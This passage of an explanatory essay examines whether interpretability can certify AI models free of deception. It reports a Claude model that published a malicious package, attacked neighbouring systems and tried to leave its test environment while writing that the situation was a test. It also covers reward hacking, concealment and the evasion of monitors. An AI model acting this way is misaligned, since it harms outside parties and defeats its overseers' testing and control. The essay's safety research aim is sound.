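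Mythos 5 also shows that a model can behave badly because it thinks it is in a test. It misbehaved on the real internet while writing that it was being tested. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it thinks it is in a test.

### What developers could have predicted

Anthropic already uses interpretability in its pre-release audits. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it examined sparse autoencoder features that *White-Box Interpretability* lists under labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic reports that in one case where Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, NLAs showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. But such a finding about one model would have given little reason to expect another to publish a malicious package. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the first four incidents it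 assessed.

Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms in ordinary tests. Mythos Preview, for example, had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. But Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution.

The UK results suggest that the failure wasn't rare in the right conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. Developers therefore needed a way to find the right situation to test, whether from a person's suggestion or an explanation of the model, rather than a mechanistic estimate of a tiny probability.

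Anthropic has since built simulated versions of several situations. These are some of its results, as the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved:

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
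| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The simulations reproduce Mythos 5's behaviour, but Anthropic designed them after the incidents. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its environment in one set of tests but took severely harmful actions in a third of runs in the other, so the simulations also don't give a single measure of how reckless a model is. The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be under ordinary conditions, because the automated tester tries to provoke misbehaviour. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they had first written, correctly, that the situation was fake.

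Replaying the real transcripts with other models gave similarly uneven results. Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost never did so where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours.

Knowing what in training caused a behaviour would be a better basis for prediction. Anthropic found such a cause for a simpler problem when NLAs helped it discover the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. It found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Mild forms of this reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes and became less common as training went on. The model argued that the tests wouldn't check something in 42% of the flagged episodes, but argued that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5%. Someone reviewing those episodes would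 have had little reason to single out the second excuse, which Mythos 5 later relied on.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training scores it, explains much of the difference between models. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, then tested it in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. This version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models that Anthropic tested did so. Reward hacking is therefore a warning sign that developers can check for during training by reading what the model does to earn its rewards.

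## Whether a large model could be certified free of deception

Anthropic's audits gave the company no reason to expect what Mythos 5 did, and its investigators still can't say for certain what the model believed at the time. Some people hope interpretability will eventually let researchers settle such questions before release, by looking inside a finished model and establishing that it is not deceiving the people who train and use it.

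Deception is especially hard to rule out from behaviour, because a capable model with a hidden goal could act exactly as a well-behaved model would whenever its input suggested it was being monitored. The main reason to study a model's internal computation is that it seems much harder to fake than the model's answers.

### Amodei's "brain scan"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known proposal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants a checkup for models that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, first to diagnose a problem and then to check whether the treatment worked.

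Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

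Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He adds that nobody had caught a model "red-handed" with deceitful thoughts in a real-world setting, so the debate about whether models might seek power rested on theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. Seeing the model's internal reasoning could supply the missing evidence.

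His optimism came from recent results. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had begun to trace circuits such as the one from Dallas to Austin. In an exercise, several teams identified a flaw that colleagues had deliberately put into a model, and some of those teams used interpretability tools. But he also thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

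### How the proposal stands in December 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the more modest goal of using interpretability in its alignment assessments by 1 October in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). It had only moderate confidence in achieving this, but high confidence in the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability.

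Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. It did not say whether this evidence had revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed. It had done less testing of its methods on deliberately misaligned models than it had intended. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) does not yet contain a replacement goal for alignment, because the company is still considering which goals would be most effective.

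None of Anthropic's formal assessments certifies that a model is free of deception. The roadmap describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage by current models as "very low (though not negligible)", based on alignment assessments and monitoring. Anthropic avoided the term "safety case" for its 2025 pilot report on this risk because it was not arguing that it had reduced the risk to a level fixed in advance.

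The target year of 2027 has not yet begun, but Lindsey explained in December that fully understanding networks is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Amodei's emphasis has changed too. In 2025, he wrote that nobody could stop the progress of AI, so interpretability had to speed up. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still lists interpretability among the factors that decide whether developers lose control of a model, along with careful training and a willingness to hold a model back.

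### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied to Amodei in a personal capacity in May 2025. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, but he no longer thinks it can. He later acknowledged that Amodei had not claimed it was the only way. Nanda accepts that behavioural tests are unreliable, but he objects that people hold those tests to a strict standard and then assume that interpretability would meet it. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current line of research will achieve this for AI far more intelligent than people.

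One obstacle to certifying a model free of deception is that interpretability tools capture its computation incompletely. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders reproduce a model's activations only approximately, and researchers can misread the features they do find. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request written in scrambled capitals, almost everything that might have explained the refusal was in the error terms, the part of the activations that the tools fail to reproduce. A mechanism for deception could also be in the error terms.

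Progress is also hard to measure, because nobody has a known correct account of what a large model computes to check explanations against. Researchers have to judge their explanations by indirect evidence of varying quality. They can create a case with a known answer by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it, but this tests only the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

Nanda also points out that models seem to contain some clean, understandable structure along with a long tail of heuristics, special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure. If he is wrong, researchers would have to understand almost everything in the model before they could rule deception out.

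Even a good tool would struggle to prove an absence. Finding a deceptive mechanism shows that one exists, but finding nothing may only mean that the search failed. Suppose that developers think there is a chance *q* that a model is deceptive, and that a scan detects deception with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan,

chance that the model is deceptive = *q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

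If *q* is 10%, a clean result from a scan that catches 90% of deceptive models reduces the chance that the model is deceptive to about 1.1%. A scan that catches 99% reduces it to about 0.1%. AI auditors using natural language autoencoders found a planted motivation in at most 15% of runs. At a 15% detection rate, a clean result would reduce the chance only to 8.6%. The detection rate for deception that nobody planted is unknown, so developers can't do this calculation for a real model.

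Scale adds to these difficulties, since most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Nanda thinks researchers can overcome this, but probably only with a lot of help from AI, which makes errors of its own. An AI system that described 30 million features with 99% accuracy would still get 300,000 wrong. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to organise its computation in ways that researchers can't interpret with their tools.

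Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Probes need little computation, so they can check everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to slower methods. The value of an internal check depends on how often it misses problems and on whether behavioural tests miss the same ones. If behavioural tests miss 20% of problems and an internal check misses 50%, and their failures are independent, 10% get past both. If the internal check misses everything the behavioural tests miss, the full 20% still get past.

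One reader suggested that developers might need much less than proof that a model is free of deception. In this reader's view, a nearly aligned model will either help its developers correct its goals or hide those goals from them, and whichever it does will become more pronounced with each new generation of models. Researchers would then only need to know whether deception is rising or falling. A trend is easier to measure than a complete absence of deception, but measured deception could also fall because newer models hide it better.

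### Running only the part that people understand

Another reader proposed a way around incomplete understanding. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, where a deceptive mechanism might be. Ideally, the reduced model would still be good enough to do research, including research on the part left out.

The reduced model wouldn't have to behave exactly like the original. If people understood everything in the reduced model, they could judge it directly, and it wouldn't matter what the original would have done. Even a close match would soon diverge from the original on any long task. If the two models chose the same next token 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without a difference would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

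According to one reply, existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the very small parts of models that researchers try to explain, far below 99.9%.

It is also unclear what the 99.9% would measure. A sparse autoencoder might reproduce 99.9% of the variation in a model's activations using features that all have sensible labels. But a label such as "legal documents" doesn't specify exactly how strongly the feature is active, which later layers also use, and the label may not describe the feature accurately. A model rebuilt from such features could therefore still contain computation that nobody understands. Parts that make sense individually could also do something unexpected in combination.

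Deception may rely on the same parts of a model as honest work. To explain a difficult idea well, a model has to predict what its reader will believe after each sentence. It could use the same ability to mislead the reader, so removing the unexplained 0.1% might leave everything it needs for deception in place.

### What a million clean tests would show

Behavioural testing is also limited, because a run of *n* clean tests leaves open a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, as with the nerve-agent requests. After a million tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in a million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Reducing the upper bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about 3 billion clean tests.

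Even this assumes that the tests are independent and that someone would notice every failure. A million tests made by rewording 1,000 situations may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent tests, which would raise the limit to 3 in a thousand. If the human or model graders recognise only a fraction *d* of the deceptive answers, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). If they recognise half, the limit for a million independent tests is 6 in a million. The purpose of deception is to make *d* small, and nobody can measure *d* without knowing which answers were deceptive.

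The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a model would deceive its developers only if it had a real opportunity to copy itself to another computer, and no test includes one. A million clean tests would then provide almost no information about that deception. Mythos 5 similarly misbehaved in a kind of exercise that Anthropic had never tried.

Looking inside a model can run into the same problem, because researchers usually run the model on some set of prompts to collect the activations that their tools analyse. A deceptive mechanism that stays inactive on those prompts may go unnoticed. The Alignment Research Center's estimates for its smallest networks come from the weights and a description of the inputs rather than from recorded activations. A certificate for a large model would need an argument of that kind, covering inputs on which nobody has run the model.

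### A terabyte and a paragraph

Some critics doubt that people could ever grasp such an argument. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, someone could probably build a far smaller and more efficient model to do the same job.

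The smallest networks provide evidence for the link between understanding and simplification. Researchers who had explained the ten-parameter network could write a simpler one by hand, but nobody can do anything similar for a large language model.

This argument makes it very unlikely that one person could hold a complete explanation of a large model in mind. But a certificate only requires an answer to one question, and that answer can be short even if the supporting argument is enormous. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line, although its proof is very long. Formal verification of a chatbot faces a different obstacle, because nobody can yet state exactly what the proof should show.

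A more serious objection to certification is Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that a shorter explanation keeps the main patterns but drops the edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They mention a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers looked at a different dataset. They also cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed responsible for one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small also did much worse on some prompts than it did on average.

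Hendrycks and Hiscott's May 2025 verdict that interpretability had produced "roughly nonexistent" returns now looks too harsh. OpenAI's toxic persona feature later gave an early warning of misalignment, and Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to help find the training data behind a fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Neither result required a complete explanation of the model, though, which is consistent with the alternative they recommend. They think AI researchers should begin with patterns across many neurons, just as weather forecasters work without tracking individual molecules. Such patterns can represent traits such as honesty, much as persona vectors do.

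This approach may well produce better forecasts of a model's general tendencies. But a pattern that represents honesty in typical cases could miss an unusual kind of lie, so if the aim is a guarantee, edge cases are as much of a problem for this approach as for circuits.

### Whether running a model is the only way to predict it

A more radical argument is that there may be no shortcut for predicting what a model will do, however long the explanation. Astronomers can calculate Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between. A system is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that advanced AI agents will plausibly be computationally irreducible.

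The argument relies on a comparison with biology. Ecologists struggle to predict how an ecosystem will respond to a new species because its many parts interact and create situations nobody could have listed beforehand. An AI agent acting in the world might be just as hard to predict. If so, the most efficient way to learn what it will do in some environment is to run it there, even for someone who knows its weights. The essay's cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons upwards. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it, and the essay describes it as a failure.

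The essay doesn't prove that neural networks are irreducible, and its argument leaves room for useful predictions. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure obey a simple law. The essay accepts that coarse models of an AI system could similarly make reliable predictions in new conditions, though only about a few things and often only about the direction of an effect.

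One reader gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Another reader noted that people predict one another quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge. The claim "this model is trying to deceive us" might be a prediction of the same sort.

The author replied that inferring an agent's intentions from its internal data requires assumptions that are not guaranteed to hold in a new environment. Another commenter objected that this replaces "likely" with "guaranteed". Almost no science outside fundamental physics offers guarantees, yet chemists make good predictions from coarse models. This is a convincing defence of using interpretability to make forecasts, but a certificate would still need a guarantee.

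The evidence from small networks partly supports both sides. Wide networks with random weights behave rather like a gas, and estimates from their weights can beat sampling. On the trained network with 432 parameters, nobody has managed even to match sampling this way. Ecologists quoted in the essay say that averaging works poorly when local interactions matter, and training seems to create such interactions. Still, the failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists.

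Running the model, the essay's preferred method, is particularly awkward as a test for deception. To learn whether a model would turn against people when it had a real chance, testers would have to give it that chance or fake one convincingly. This is why several of the essay's critics want to look inside the model first, even if they learn only coarse facts.

Even a complete understanding of a model would leave out its surroundings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic explanations concern a single network, whereas the system that acts in the world may include tools, stored notes and other models. Several networks working together may behave in ways that no analysis of one of them would reveal. A certificate for a model therefore wouldn't automatically cover an agent built from it.

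### Whether people can understand what models have learned

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also identify an assumption behind the whole field, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system such as a large neural network, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it.

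The principle could fail if models use concepts that people cannot learn. A model may use concepts that people don't yet understand. People could learn many of these, as students learn new mathematics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones people cannot learn "alien concepts". If a model depends heavily on alien concepts, people might be unable to explain it with interpretability methods.

They explicitly offer no argument that the principle is true and invite others to state it precisely and prove it. They took the idea from the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps there is also a class of minds that can all understand one another, but nobody has defined it. Simulation is also not the same as understanding. Someone with enough paper and patience could in principle work through every multiplication in a language model without learning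 why it gives its answers.

The weak form isn't enough for a certificate, because the part of the model that people don't understand might be the part that produces the deception. The strong form would be enough in principle, but even if there is an explanation that people could understand, they might not be able to find it before the model's release. Christiano's second bet is that finding it is not much harder than training the model, and he gives that less than even odds.

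Many people hope that AI systems will do the searching. Nanda says he can't predict what AI might achieve with the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, and he exempts that possibility from his pessimism. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. But Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, don't think highly reliable methods for aligning superintelligent AI are just a year or two away, even if AI speeds up the research.

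Relying on AIs as researchers also raises the original question again, because they might be deceptive too. People can check some of their claims without trusting them. For example, if an AI researcher says that a model will lie in response to a certain prompt, anyone can run the prompt. But to accept a claim that the model will never lie, people have to trust the researcher or an argument that they can verify independently.

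### Evidence that would persuade a decision-maker

Amodei hopes that if a scan found deception in a model that had never visibly misbehaved, the evidence would help resolve a polarised debate. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that such evidence probably wouldn't persuade enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing the model.

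Redwood Research gives the example of a probe for deception that becomes more active when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. This might alarm specialists, but an executive or a minister would have to make a large sacrifice because of a measurement they can't interpret, from a method whose reliability is disputed. Redwood Research expects that the measurement won't persuade them, even if theory and experiments strongly support the method. To persuade them, the evidence would have to lead to behaviour that ordinary people can recognise as bad, and even that might not be enough.

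Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 is consistent with this. Its researchers know these tools as well as anyone, yet they trusted what the model wrote more than they trusted the tools. Lindsey now lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment among the things developers increasingly need.

Internal evidence could still help people find a convincing demonstration. If a feature suggested that a model was hiding something, researchers could search for a prompt on which it openly misbehaves. Redwood Research warns that researchers would have to show they hadn't searched too hard, because with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also help to interpret misbehaviour after the fact. If a model sabotaged safety research, for instance, its activations might help show whether this was deliberate. Employees who found the evidence convincing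 could also watch the model more closely without waiting for everyone else to agree.

A company may too readily believe a scan that finds no deception, because the result would support a release it already wants and its decision-makers would have little incentive to ask how often the scan misses deception. One commenter on Nanda's argument, who had worked in neuroscience, worried about this kind of overconfidence and called for serious work on what the methods fail to catch. Redwood Research suggests that developers could commit in advance to act on certain internal evidence, perhaps through a binding contract. They would then have to agree on what counts as a worrying result before they knew which model it would delay.
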